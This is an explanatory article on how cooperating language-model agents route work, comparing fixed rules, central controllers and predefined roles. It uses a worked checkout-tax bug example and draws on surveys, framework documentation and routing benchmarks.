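# Task routing among cooperating language-model agents: fixed rules, a central controller or predefined roles

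## What task routing is, and how the three designs differ

Task routing means choosing which agent receives a piece of work next, and with what information, when several language-model agents share one job. People build such systems for purposes such as software development, research and customer service. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), gives a common reason for using several agents. As a task grows, the instructions and material that one agent would need start to interfere with each other, so designers split the job among specialists.

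Once cooperating agents have split up a task, task routing determines which of them works next. Programmers can write the routing rules in advance. A central controller can assign the work during the run. Or each agent can have a predefined role, such as manager, developer or tester, and the roles determine who hands work to whom. Many systems combine these designs.

### Agents, handoffs and traces

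A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a code runner. Qi and colleagues break the loop into steps: the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons, plans, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and stores the result. Several agents can run on the same model. In CAMEL, an early system that pairs an "AI user" agent with an "AI assistant" agent, both use the same model and differ mainly in their instructions.

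A handoff is a transfer of work from one agent to another, including the text and files that go with it. Either an agent or ordinary code can start the transfer. Some developers use the word more narrowly. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes a handoff in OpenAI's Swarm framework as an agent's transfer of a live conversation to another agent.

A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and routing decisions in one run. Qi and colleagues use the related word "trajectory" for the actions, messages and intermediate reasoning that a run produces.

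### An example: the wrong checkout total

Suppose a customer of an online shop buys goods priced at 100 dollars with a discount code for 20 percent off, in a place with a 10 percent sales tax. The total should be 88 dollars, with 80 for the goods and 8 in tax. The shop charges 90 because its software calculates the tax on the full 100 dollars. The customer's bug report gives both totals correctly but wrongly blames the error on the shop setting its tax rate too high. The rate in the shop's settings is the correct 10 percent.

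Four agents share the repair. A triage agent reads the report and works out what kind of fault it describes, a developer agent changes the code, a tester agent checks the change, and a release agent puts it into the live shop.

The false detail is dangerous because it could lead the developer agent to a wrong fix that appears to work. If the agent lowers the tax rate to 8 percent, the customer's order comes to exactly 88 dollars, and a test that repeats only that order will pass. But customers without a discount code would then pay 108 dollars for the same goods instead of the correct 110.

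### Routing as a function

Call the task *x* (here, the bug report) and the record of the run so far *h*. Routing is then a function *R*:

*R*(*x*, *h*) = (*a*, *c*)

Here *a* is the agent that works next and *c* is the information it receives. The system adds the agent's output to the record and runs *R* again on the longer record, until *R* returns a signal to stop. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how errors travel in six frameworks (software kits for building agent systems) and described all six by much the same cycle, in which the system selects an agent, shows it some view of the context, and appends its output to a shared state.

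It is easy to overlook *c* when thinking about *a*. After the triage agent finishes, any of the three designs would probably pick the developer agent next. But the developer agent might receive the customer's full report, a summary of it, or only a one-line instruction to correct the tax rate. With only the instruction, it would have no totals to check whether the rate is wrong.

The function also covers systems where agents work in parallel, for which *R* returns several pairs at once. It also covers systems where no single component computes *R*. Qi and colleagues, for example, describe AgentNet, in which the agents have their own routers and decide locally whether to pass a task on.

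### Chain, star and mesh

A topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Xie and colleagues write out three basic ones for five agents, as lists of one-way links:

- In a chain, each agent can send only to the next one, which takes 4 links.
- In a star, one hub exchanges messages with the other four agents, who cannot reach one another directly. That takes 8 links.
- In a mesh, every agent can send to every other, which takes 20.

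For *n* agents, the counts are *n* − 1, 2(*n* − 1) and *n*(*n* − 1), so the mesh's count grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

For the checkout bug, a chain would run from triage through developer and tester to release. A strict chain has no link back from the tester agent, so a failed test cannot return to the developer agent unless the designer adds one. In a star, the tester agent sees what the customer wrote only if the hub passes it on. In a mesh, it can read the triage agent's messages directly, along with every other agent's.

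Most other patterns are variations on these. The hybrid topology in *Agents that Matter* (2026) is a star whose workers can also message each other. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a shared message pool, where agents publish messages and each subscribes to those that fit its profile. "Independent" agents never talk to each other, but definitions of this pattern differ. *Agents that Matter* gives them no links and returns the first successful attempt, whereas *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) links each of them to an aggregator.

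A communication topology limits how tasks can be routed but doesn't fully determine it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* lists the topology and the orchestration policy as separate parts of a system, and Qi and colleagues treat routing as a mechanism within a topology. In AutoGen, an open-source framework in which agents hold a group chat, every participant reads the whole conversation, so Xie and colleagues class it as a mesh. But the framework still has to choose the next speaker based on that shared history, and a single component, which can be a model, may make that choice.

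### Who decides, on what basis, and who may talk to whom

Tran and colleagues classify agent systems along several dimensions, two of which, strategy and structure, directly concern routing. Strategy can be rule-based, role-based or model-based, and structure can be centralised, decentralised or hierarchical.

Under a rule-based strategy, agents' interactions are strictly controlled by predefined rules, such as majority voting or a peer-review procedure in which agents criticise and revise each other's output. Under a role-based strategy, each agent works on its own part of the overall goal, usually according to its expertise. Under a model-based strategy, agents make probabilistic decisions based on what they perceive and the goals they share, for instance by estimating what a partner is trying to do. Structure describes which agents make the decisions. A centralised structure concentrates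 decisions in one agent, a decentralised one spreads them over many, and a hierarchical one arranges agents in layers with different levels of authority.

In this scheme, fixed rules and predefined roles are strategies, while a central controller is a structure. Each system has both a strategy and a structure, so the three designs cannot be points on a single scale. Fixed rules provide a basis for routing decisions, while a central controller makes those decisions. Having a controller usually determines which agents can communicate as well, since under the definition of centralised control in *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the other agents communicate only with the controller. Roles divide up the jobs, and if the designer has also put the roles in order, they fix the handoffs too. The two lists of Tran and colleagues overlap slightly, since their table defines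 the role-based strategy by "predefined roles or communication structure", and communication structure is meant to be the subject of the other list.

A central controller is the one component that assigns work and collects results. Developers also call it an orchestrator, supervisor, manager or lead agent, and call the agents under it workers or subagents. The controller can be a person, a language model or an ordinary program. Among the examples that Luo and colleagues describe, the controller in Coscientist, a system for scientific experiments, is a human operator. LLM-Blender's controller compares candidate answers in pairs and fuses the best of them, and Meta-Prompting's is a language model that breaks the task into subtasks and assigns them. A short program that sends every report containing the word "checkout" to the developer agent would be both a central controller and a set of fixed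 rules if all work passed through it.

Workers can also have roles. Xie and colleagues combine predefined roles with a central controller in the framework CrewAI, where a manager agent directs a researcher, a developer and a reviewer, none of which reads the others' raw messages. Their LangChain set-up also has roles (product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer), but its agents run in a fixed order, which is about the simplest routing rule possible.

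The designs still differ in their pure forms. Say the tester agent tries an order without a discount code and finds that the total is wrong. All three designs can send the work back to the developer agent, but for different reasons. With fixed rules, it goes back because a programmer wrote a line for failed tests. With predefined roles, it goes back because the tester's job description names the developer as the recipient of failed work. A controller would read the test result and might choose the developer, or might send the report back to triage if the result suggests that the diagnosis was wrong.

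| Design | Who decides | When | Flexibility during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The programmer, whose conditions ordinary code applies | Before the run | Low: unforeseen cases need a default route or a person |
| Central controller | The controller, often a language model | During the run, as results come in | High: it can reorder, repeat or skip steps |
| Predefined roles | The designer, who sets each role's job and place in the order | Mostly before the run | Medium: agents choose how to do their own job, but the path between jobs changes little |

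Timing can vary independently of the rest. Tran and colleagues treat it as a further dimension, distinguishing static systems, whose collaboration channels the designer sets in advance, from dynamic ones, in which, for example, a management agent assigns roles during the run. A system that assigns roles during the run would not fit the last row of the table, which covers predefined roles.

### One system, several labels

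Researchers classify the same system differently, perhaps because their labels describe different aspects of it. Tran and colleagues call CAMEL hierarchical, while Luo and colleagues call it a hybrid. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call it flat, meaning that all agents talk to each other in both directions. Xie and colleagues call it a mesh.

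Researchers have given MetaGPT even more labels. It imitates a software company, with agents such as a product manager, an architect and an engineer who follow written operating procedures. Guo and colleagues list it as both layered and a shared message pool, and *DiLLS* (2026) also uses it as the example of a shared pool. Luo and colleagues count it as centralised, Tran and colleagues discuss it among the decentralised systems, and Qi and colleagues call it a hybrid. Huang and colleagues classify it as linear, and Xie and colleagues as a chain. Tran and colleagues place ChatDev, another simulated software company, under both the decentralised and hierarchical headings in the same survey.

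These disagreements arise mostly because the papers look at different things, not because any of them is mistaken. Luo and colleagues look at authority, and MetaGPT has managers who control the roles and phases. Guo and colleagues look at where messages go, and Huang and colleagues look at the direction in which work moves. A label can also leave out important detail. Xie and colleagues note that later roles in their MetaGPT "chain" read several earlier documents, so the reviewer sees the requirements and the design as well as the code. A tester agent in that sort of chain might well see what the customer originally reported, but it would not in a strict chain.

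Sometimes different systems share the same name. Huang and colleagues ran CAMEL with two agents. With two agents, a star and a mesh are identical, with two links each, so calling the system "flat" rules out very little. The version that Xie and colleagues describe has a task giver, a coder and a reviewer that all share one dialogue. With three agents, a star has four links and a mesh has six, so the label "flat" is more informative.

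This makes comparisons between designs harder to interpret than their headlines suggest. Huang and colleagues, for example, compare linear with hierarchical structures by testing particular systems of each kind. One of the linear systems is Self-collaboration, with an analyst, a coder and a tester. One of the hierarchical systems is MAD, in which two agents debate and a third judges. The researchers made one agent at a time faulty, which meant the only coder in Self-collaboration but just one of the two debaters in MAD. If MAD copes better, the reason could be its structure, or it could be the second debater, which is working on the same question and may well get it right. Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer, but that explanation has as much to do with duplicated work as with the reporting structure. Their use of "hierarchical" is also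 inconsistent, since they formally define it as a tree without loops, but their shorthand for it, A → (B ↔ C), has a loop between B and C.

Other studies change fewer things at once. *Agents that Matter* defines each topology as a fixed set of agents and a set of links. But its centralised version also has one agent assign subtasks, trade findings with the workers over several rounds and write the final answer, so who decides changes along with the links. Xie and colleagues come closest to varying the links alone, in a calibration run where five agents only passed on a random codeword. That is a clean test of topology, but the task is very different from repairing a checkout.

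Isolating the effect of a controller would take a different experiment, one that keeps the agents, their instructions and what each agent can read the same, and changes only what computes *R*. The experiment could use a group chat like AutoGen's, with a model choosing the next speaker in half of the runs and a fixed speaking order in the rest.

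## Routing by fixed rules

In a system with fixed rules, a programmer writes the routing function *R* before the run, as conditions that ordinary code can check. The technique is older than language models. *Content-Based Router*, an entry in Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference work on connecting business software, describes a component that picks a channel for each message based on the data inside. In its example, "widget" messages go to one channel, "gadget" messages to another, and everything else to a third.

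Agent systems put agents at the ends of those channels. A single step runs as follows:

1. An input arrives, such as a bug report or the output of the agent that has just finished.
2. The code reads certain fields of the input.
3. It checks those fields against the conditions until one matches.
4. It calls the agent that the programmer paired with that condition, and passes along the information the programmer chose for that case.
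5. The agent's output changes the recorded state, and the cycle starts again.

Language models return free text, and ordinary code can't reliably judge what a paragraph means, so designers often require the agent to return specific fields that the code can read. In the email example in *Edges*, a page in Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation, a spam-detection agent must return a true-or-false field called `is_spam` along with its reason, and the routing code checks only `is_spam`.

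Fixed rules can route tasks by more than topic. *ORCH* (2026), a paper on merging several agents' analyses, also lists threshold gates, which give a task to a stronger agent if the task's estimated difficulty exceeds a set value, and fallbacks, which call a checking agent if verification fails.

### Tables, state machines and graphs

The simplest form is a condition table, which lists conditions and the agent assigned to each. The order matters when two conditions can be true at once. In Microsoft's switch-case, the code tries the cases in order, stops at the first match and uses a default if none matches. Microsoft's framework also lets programmers put a separate condition on each link, in which case several conditions or none may be true. In the two-way Python version of the email example, both conditions are false if the code cannot parse the agent's output. Neither handler would then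 receive the email, and the run would end normally with no result, because a workflow counts as complete once it has no work left.

A state machine also records where the work stands. Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration*, written by the developer of a tool that runs coding agents in parallel, describes tasks that move from open to claimed, in progress, done and closed. Code moves a task to each new state when a defined trigger occurs.

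A graph with conditional edges works similarly, with agents or pieces of code as its nodes. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, distinguish the transitions a graph permits, which the designer can declare before the run, from the conditional routing that selects among them during the run. A graph for the checkout repair could omit any link from triage to release, so that no combination of field values could put an untested change into the live shop.

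Here is a small state machine for that repair:

```
state = "new";  failed_tests = 0

repeat:
    if state is "new":
        call triage with the report
    else if state is "triaged" and fault in ("settings", "calculation"):
        call developer with the report and the diagnosis
    else if state is "changed":
        call tester with the report and the change
    else if state is "tests failed" and failed_tests < 3:
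        call developer with the report, the change and the test results
    else if state is "tests passed":
        call release with the change
    else if state is "released":
        stop
    else:
        send the whole record to a person and stop

    read the new state (and, after triage, the fault) from the output
    if this agent may not set that state:  state = "unknown"
    if state is "tests failed":  add 1 to failed_tests
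```

The final `else` is the default branch, which handles a triage result with any other fault type, a developer agent that reports nothing to change, and a third failed test. The only loop runs between the developer and tester agents, so the limit on failed tests also ensures that the run ends after at most eight agent calls, provided every call returns. The workflow also needs a time limit for agents that hang. Bernstein's code checks whether running agents are still responding and retries stalled tasks.

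Suppose the triage agent accepts the customer's explanation and records the fault as "settings". The developer agent lowers the tax rate, the tester agent repeats only the customer's order and reports a pass, and the release agent puts the change live. All the rules worked as written, but customers without a discount code now pay too little. A stricter condition for release, such as a passing test on an order without a discount, would have blocked the change, but someone had to think of it before the run.

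### Queues and message buses

When many tasks are waiting, the rules must also set their order. Bernstein fetches the open tasks on each pass of its scheduling loop and groups them by role, such as backend, frontend or testing. For each role that lacks workers, it picks the highest-priority batch and starts a new agent on one to three of those tasks. The agent exits when it finishes them. Routing therefore depends on a role tag assigned before a task enters the queue, and untagged tasks go to a default pool. No model takes part in the scheduling, but if the user supplies a goal without a plan, a model first splits the goal into tasks.

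A message bus lets an agent send work without knowing which agent will receive it. Agents publish messages under topics and subscribe to the topics they handle, and a router delivers each message to the agents subscribed to its topic. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a security team's alerts. A triage agent classifies each alert by severity and type. Serious network alerts then go to a network investigator, and alerts about credentials go to an identity analyst. Either agent can publish a request for more context, which another agent fulfils, and the findings go to an agent that coordinates the response.

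Subscriptions let a team add an agent without changing the others. In the online shop, a new agent that looks for other orders with the wrong total could subscribe to "checkout fault" and start receiving reports, with no change to triage or development. But the routing rules are then spread across all the subscriptions, and nobody may have checked that they cover every topic. According to CloudAMQP's *Collecting unroutable messages in a RabbitMQ alternate exchange*, RabbitMQ, a common message broker, either returns a message that matches no queue to its sender or silently drops it, depending on a flag in the message's header. Brokers also offer a default branch for such messages. Red Hat's *Alternate Exchange* describes a second destination for messages that match nothing, with a guard that stops messages that fail there from circulating forever.

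### Keywords, classifiers and model-filled branches

People use the word "rules" for routers that work quite differently. In the narrowest sense, a rule matches keywords or flags. For example, a rule might call the developer agent if the report contains "checkout". A person wrote the condition and can explain why it is there.

A text classifier is also ordinary code, but engineers don't write the boundaries between its routes by hand. They may train it on labelled requests, or give it a sample text for each route and have it pick the route whose sample is most similar to the request. TF-IDF, a common measure of similarity, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare words. Such a router can return the same answer every time for the same request, but engineers can't trace its choice of agent to a single line of code.

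Microsoft's email workflow has a fixed graph and a very simple condition, but a model fills in the field that the condition tests. A three-way version adds the label "Uncertain", which leads to manual review. The sample's instructions to the spam-detection agent include "be less confident in your assessments" so that the model will use this label. Deleting that instruction could change where many emails go without changing any rule. The checkout program above also routes on model output, since the triage agent supplies the fault type and the tester agent supplies the verdict.

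Software frameworks support several of these routing methods at once. Krishnamaneni and Kurni reviewed the documentation of four frameworks in November 2026. LangGraph has conditional edges and CrewAI has a flow router, while AutoGen, which Microsoft has archived in favour of its Agent Framework, can have a model select the next speaker. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets either code or a model direct the work. One can therefore tell little about how a team's routing works from the framework it uses.

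Neither hand-written rules nor a trained classifier helps much if the visible features of a request don't indicate where it should go. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examines a question-answering system that had to choose among five search workflows. Rules based on query length, question marks and Danish question words chose correctly 38.4 percent of the time, against 20 percent for random guessing, and never correctly chose two of the five. Always using one particular workflow gave slightly better results than following the rules. The best trained classifier was little help either, since it sent over 90 percent of 5,000 new user queries to that same workflow.

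### The OrchestraBench routing test

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared flag matching, text similarity and a language model as routers on the same cases. This comparison was separate from their experiments with deliberately injected failures. Each router had to choose one of four actions: call a tool directly, run code, split the task up, or answer by reasoning alone. Choosing how to handle a task is similar to choosing an agent, but not identical.

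The researchers labelled the 26 cases themselves. In 16 ordinary cases, surface flags attached to the task matched its intent, while in the other 10 the flags were missing or misleading but the written description made the intent clear. The flag router used keywords, flags and a complexity score. The text-similarity router used TF-IDF to compare the description with a fixed sample for each action. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received both the description and the metadata. The baseline was a fixed router that always chose the same action.

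| Router | 16 ordinary cases | 10 cases with bad flags | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Keywords and flags | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Text similarity | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Language model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The flag router did worse on the bad-flag cases than a router that ignored its input, so misleading flags were worse than no information. A simple text comparison got all ten right, so the flag router failed because it did not use the description, not because the cases were inherently hard.

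Chen and colleagues built the ten cases so that the flags would not match the intent, and they call the set a deliberate worst case, so the flag router's score of zero does not estimate how often such routers fail in practice. Ten cases is also a small sample, even for cases of this kind: the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 28 percent for the flag router and from 72 to 100 percent for the language model. The language model repeated its perfect score in three passes, so the test was too easy to show where that router would start to fail.

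The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of cases. If *p* is the share of tasks with bad flags, these results imply an accuracy of 1 − *p* for the flag router and 0.875(1 − *p*) + *p* for text similarity. The two are equal at *p* = 1/9, so the flag router would be more accurate if fewer than about 11 percent of a company's tasks had bad flags, even though it scored 62 percent here against 92 for text similarity. This threshold is very rough because it rests on two mistakes by the text-similarity router. A team would need to know its own *p* before drawing any conclusion from the last column.

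Word matching can also fail on cases that were not designed to defeat it. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, studied a workplace assistant with 110 agents and 584 tools. They had a language model choose tools from either the full catalogue or a shortlist of 20. They measured F1, which combines the share of suitable tools that the router finds with the share of its choices that are suitable. With a shortlist based on matching words, F1 was 32.8 percent, lower than the 42.1 percent with no shortlist, because tools for email, writing and project tracking share so much vocabulary. A shortlist based on embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, raised F1 to 52.5 percent. The language model also did worse with more agents, since its F1 without a shortlist was 58.2 percent when there were only 10.

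### Unforeseen cases and silent misroutes

Tran and colleagues note that a rule-based system may respond badly to a situation its rules don't cover, or need someone to revise the rules by hand. If the system has a sensible default branch, this failure is less serious than one where a rule matches but sends the work to the wrong place, because the trace shows that nothing matched and a person can take over. Chen and colleagues point out that a misrouted task still yields a plausible-looking response, so the failure is often silent.

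Suppose the shop's programmer adds a rule that makes reports containing the words "tax rate" skip triage and go to an agent that edits the shop's settings. That agent lowers the rate, and the customer is satisfied. The default branch doesn't run, because a rule matched.

High average accuracy can hide a keyword router's failures on less common types of request. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, tested routing in an IBM system for monitoring computer infrastructure, using 351 requests to four agents. Every router they tried was more than 90 percent accurate, but 289 of the requests were to map one data schema to another, so a router that always chose schema mapping would have scored 82 percent. Nearly all the mapping requests began with the word "map", which a keyword rule caught. However, the keyword router almost never sent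 requests for database-style queries to the right agent. Users typically begin these requests with "show" or "display", and the rules either sent them to the agent that draws charts or didn't route them at all.

The deployed IBM router applies keyword rules first and asks a language model only if no rule matches. It did slightly worse than the language model alone, because a matching rule overrode the model even when the model would have been right. Siddharth and colleagues recommend keeping rules only for patterns that are almost always correct, or giving them to the model as hints. A program generated the requests and the labels, and real operators may phrase requests less regularly, so the "map" rule would probably perform less well in practice.

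Programmers can add checks against misrouting to the code that receives each message. In Microsoft's sample, the handler for legitimate mail raises an error if it receives a message labelled as spam. This catches a wrongly wired graph but not a wrong label, because if the model labels a spam email "NotSpam", the label matches the handler. The handler on the default branch accepts only messages labelled "Uncertain" and raises an error for anything else, so an unexpected label would stop the run without reaching a reviewer.

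The destination of the default branch also matters. When Gillespie and Perry tested a router on their full catalogue, its most common error was sending specialists' requests to general-purpose agents, which it did in 19 percent of its choices. That router was a language model, but a default branch that leads to a general assistant carries a similar risk, since the assistant will usually produce some answer. Sending these requests to a person instead makes it clear that no rule matched, but takes up that person's time.

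### How rule sets grow

Tran and colleagues warn that the number of rules can grow exponentially as tasks become more complex. One yes-or-no condition separates 2 cases, two conditions separate 4, and ten separate 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the right agent depended on every combination of ten conditions, a programmer would have to write 1,024 rules.

A rule set rarely needs a separate rule for every combination of conditions, because most conditions matter only in some states. The checkout program needs only seven branches because it doesn't check the test results until there are some. A default branch covers all remaining combinations. I think ordered tables are usually hard to maintain because their rules overlap.

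Each rule may be sensible by itself, but any two that can match the same report need a deliberate order, and ten rules form 45 pairs to check. If one rule sends reports containing "refund" to the billing agent and another sends those containing "checkout" to the developer agent, a request for a refund after a checkout error goes to the agent whose rule comes first. Adding a rule near the top can therefore reroute reports that a lower rule used to handle correctly.

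Enterprise Integration Patterns similarly warns that the router in ordinary business software can need frequent maintenance. Siddharth and colleagues note that a rule-based router needs new rules for each new agent, whereas their language-model router can read the description that every agent already publishes.

### Scheduling without model calls

In return for this upkeep, a team can route tasks without calling a model. Bernstein's scheduler is plain Python, so it uses no tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for models) on scheduling, as its developer says. It also makes the same decision whenever the queue and agent states are the same, so a programmer can reproduce a scheduling bug and write a test for it.

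The evidence for the developer's broader efficiency claims is much weaker. It comes from a competition in which an earlier version of the tool used a language model as manager. The system completed more than 737 tasks in about 47 hours, but only around 3 of its 12 agents did real work, and the others ran out of assignments whenever the manager stalled. Bernstein labels these figures an anecdote from a personal sprint, with no raw data published. Bernstein's companion page *Deterministic vs. LLM-Based Orchestration* nevertheless calls them "measured numbers", while its *Zero LLM coordination* page acknowledges that the developer has not published a controlled benchmark.

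Even with raw data, the comparison would not isolate the scheduler's effect. The redesign also replaced long-running agents with ones that exit after one to three tasks, and it replaced agents' own reports of success with checks that files exist and tests pass. Either change could account for much of any improvement. For example, an agent that exits after its last task cannot sit idle afterwards, regardless of how the task was assigned.

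The developer acknowledges two drawbacks. Someone has to clarify vague requests before they enter the queue, because the scheduler cannot determine whether "add tests" means tests of single functions or of the whole system. The scheduler also does not revise a plan that turns out to be wrong halfway through, so a person or an agent has to notice the problem and add new tasks to the queue.

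## Routing by a central controller

Unlike Bernstein's scheduler, a central controller can revise a plan that turns out to be wrong, because it reads each result before assigning the next piece of work and, in most current systems, is a language model that can interpret the result.

### The controller's loop

With the same four agents as workers, a controller might repair the checkout bug like this:

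1. It splits the task into subtasks: find the cause, change the code, test the change and release it.
2. It chooses a worker for the next subtask, starting with the triage agent.
3. It writes the assignment: explain why this order came to 90 dollars instead of 88, treat the customer's remark about the tax rate as unconfirmed, and name the setting or line of code at fault.
4. It reads the result. The triage agent replies that the rate is correct and that the code taxes the price before the discount.
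5. It revises the plan. Because the fault is in the calculation, it adds a test of an order without a discount code, then goes back to step 2.
6. When no subtasks remain, it combines the results into a reply to the customer.
7. It stops.

The controller only writes text, and ordinary code carries out the transfer. In *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (Jin, Collins and colleagues, 2025), the controller reasons about a question, then writes the name of another model and a query between two markers. String-matching code extracts both, calls that model and appends the answer to the controller's context. The cycle repeats until the controller writes a final answer or reaches a cap on the number of calls.

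Even a well-chosen worker can fail if its assignment is badly written. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that each worker needs an objective, an output format, and guidance on which tools and sources to use. The objective also has to be correct, because a clear instruction such as "lower the tax rate" can still be the wrong one.

Some controllers skip step 5. In a code sample from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a lead agent splits a research question into parts, runs a separate worker on each part in parallel, waits for all of them to finish and writes a combined answer. If two workers contradict each other, the program has no step for sending either one back to redo its work.

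### What the controller keeps in memory

A controller that loses track of what it has tried may assign the same work again. To address this, Microsoft researchers built Magentic-One in 2024, a team of agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code, with a controller that keeps two written records. The task ledger holds the facts given in the request, the facts still to look up or work out, educated guesses, and the plan. At each step, the controller records in the progress ledger whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which worker should act next, and what to tell that worker. After too many steps without progress, the controller rewrites the facts and the plan in the task ledger.

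In the checkout case, the controller should list the two totals as given facts and the customer's explanation as a guess. If it lists the explanation as a fact, it may repeat that explanation in every assignment it writes.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans its approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off the agent's context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates workers with specific research tasks. Each worker searches the web independently, evaluates the results and returns its findings to the lead agent.

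Early versions delegated badly. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of agents that started 50 workers for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted each other with updates. Anthropic dealt with this mainly by rewriting the prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that the lead agent's prompt even specified how many workers to start. This is a fixed rule, but the model can misapply it because it is written in prose.

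Code can set firmer limits. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a system for long research tasks in which the program around the controller allows at most 16 workers over the whole run. The program also withholds the tool for sending the final report until a later stage, so the controller can't send the report before then.

### Short-lived workers and standing teams

Many controllers create a worker for one bounded subtask and discard it once it returns a result. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes how the agent Pi starts each worker as a separate process. The parent can follow the worker's progress and cost, but the two cannot exchange messages during the run, so the parent cannot correct a worker that is going in the wrong direction.

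Anthropic contrasts such workers with standing teams, whose members claim tasks from a shared queue and keep running between tasks. In its example, a team migrates a large codebase to a new framework, and each agent takes one service and learns its dependencies and tests. When workers claim their own tasks, they take over part of the routing decision from the controller.

Standing teams also make the controller's job harder. One agent may finish in two minutes and another in twenty, so the controller has to handle half-complete work. Two agents may edit the same file without knowing it. A long-lived worker probably carries its misunderstandings into the next task along with what it has learned, while Bernstein's short-lived agents carry over little of either.

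*ArcticSwarm* falls between these designs. Its workers are long-lived, but the program swaps a worker's instructions, tools and profile at each assignment, so the same process can browse the web for one task and review findings for the next.

### What a coordinator adds to a router

Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a large retailer replaced its chatbot's router with a controller, which Microsoft calls a coordinator. The router detected what the customer wanted and sent the request to exactly one agent. Microsoft calls this routing deterministic, although the router was already a language model. The controller is also a language model, but it plans instead of only picking one agent.

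Suppose a customer asks whether a jacket is in stock and where last week's order is. The old router had to choose between the inventory agent and the order agent, so half the question would probably have gone unanswered. The coordinator can call both, decide which to call first, and combine their replies. It also uses the earlier conversation to interpret the request.

In first tests, Microsoft found a notable slowdown even with only two agents. Both planning and the calls themselves contributed to it. The coordinator took further time to recognise requests it should not handle, such as abuse and off-topic questions. Microsoft gives no figures. At the same time, the retailer turned its agents from modules in one application into separate services reached over a network, and the tests reused the old prompts without tuning them for the new design. It is therefore unclear from these tests how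 much of the delay comes from having a coordinator.

One remedy under consideration is to let simple queries bypass the coordinator, so that something like the old router would handle part of the traffic again.

### The information bottleneck

When workers can talk only to the controller, one worker's discovery reaches another only if the first worker reports it and the controller both sees why it matters and includes it in the other worker's next assignment. If each of these three steps independently succeeded 90 percent of the time, the discovery would arrive about 73 percent of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which a security worker finds a flaw in how users log in. The flaw also affects the work of the agent reviewing the software's architecture, but that agent won't learn of it unless the controller recognizes that it's relevant.

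Workers usually condense their findings before passing them to the controller. In another of Anthropic's examples, a worker looks up a customer's order history of more than 2,000 tokens and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. It does this because irrelevant material takes up the controller's context and can make its answers worse. But the worker must decide what is relevant before anyone knows what the other workers will need.

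Suppose the shop also accepts manufacturers' coupons, and tax on those orders is due on the full price. A worker reads this rule in the settings, but it was assigned to check the tax rate, so it reports only that the rate is correct. The controller, unaware of the rule, then tells the developer agent to calculate tax after all discounts. This corrects the customer's order but makes the tax wrong on every order with a manufacturer's coupon.

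A central controller has many more options when choosing what to pass on than when choosing a worker. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) defines each controller call as a choice of one worker and any subset of the outputs collected so far. With *M* workers and *k* earlier outputs, the controller has *M* × 2ᵏ possible calls. Four workers and five outputs give 128 possible calls, because each worker can receive any of 32 selections. The count would be higher if the controller could also shorten outputs before forwarding them.

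*ArcticSwarm* relieves the bottleneck with a shared bulletin board. A worker with access to the board could read about the coupon rule without waiting for the controller to forward it, but would still have to recognise that the rule mattered.

### Training the controller

Most of the controllers described so far follow a prompt. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that hand-written coordination would give way to models trained to start and direct other agents. Training can also make a controller cheaper. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) takes a system for formal planning problems in which a leading language model chooses the next agent at every step, and replaces that model with a policy learned from successful runs. The method treats every choice in a run as correct if the run ended in a valid plan. This provides plenty of training examples, but it also rewards any useless steps in those runs.

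Reinforcement learning instead scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys this work and divides the controller's job into five decisions:

- when to create a worker
- whom to give the work to
- how to communicate with the workers
- how to combine their results
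- when to stop

A controller's decision to create a worker is hard to score because the run doesn't show what would have happened if the controller had done the work itself. Even when the result is good, the controller might have done just as well alone.

Training can fail in two ways. In serial collapse, the controller stops delegating and does everything itself, one step after another. It may also give nearly all the work to one worker that happened to be slightly better than average. Zhang found no general remedy for this second kind of collapse.

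The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the best-documented commercial example of a trained controller. As Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* explains, the company trained only the controller and kept the workers frozen, meaning that training did not change them. The controller can direct up to 100 workers over 1,500 steps. Zhang gives its reward as

*r* = *r*(performance) + λ₁ *r*(parallel) + λ₂ *r*(finish)

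The parallel term rewards running workers at the same time, to prevent serial collapse. The finish term discourages the controller from starting pointless workers just to collect the parallel reward. Moonshot lowers the weights of both terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that the final reward depends only on performance. Zhang warns that serial collapse can return as these extra rewards fade, and that Moonshot has not disclosed enough for others to reproduce the training.

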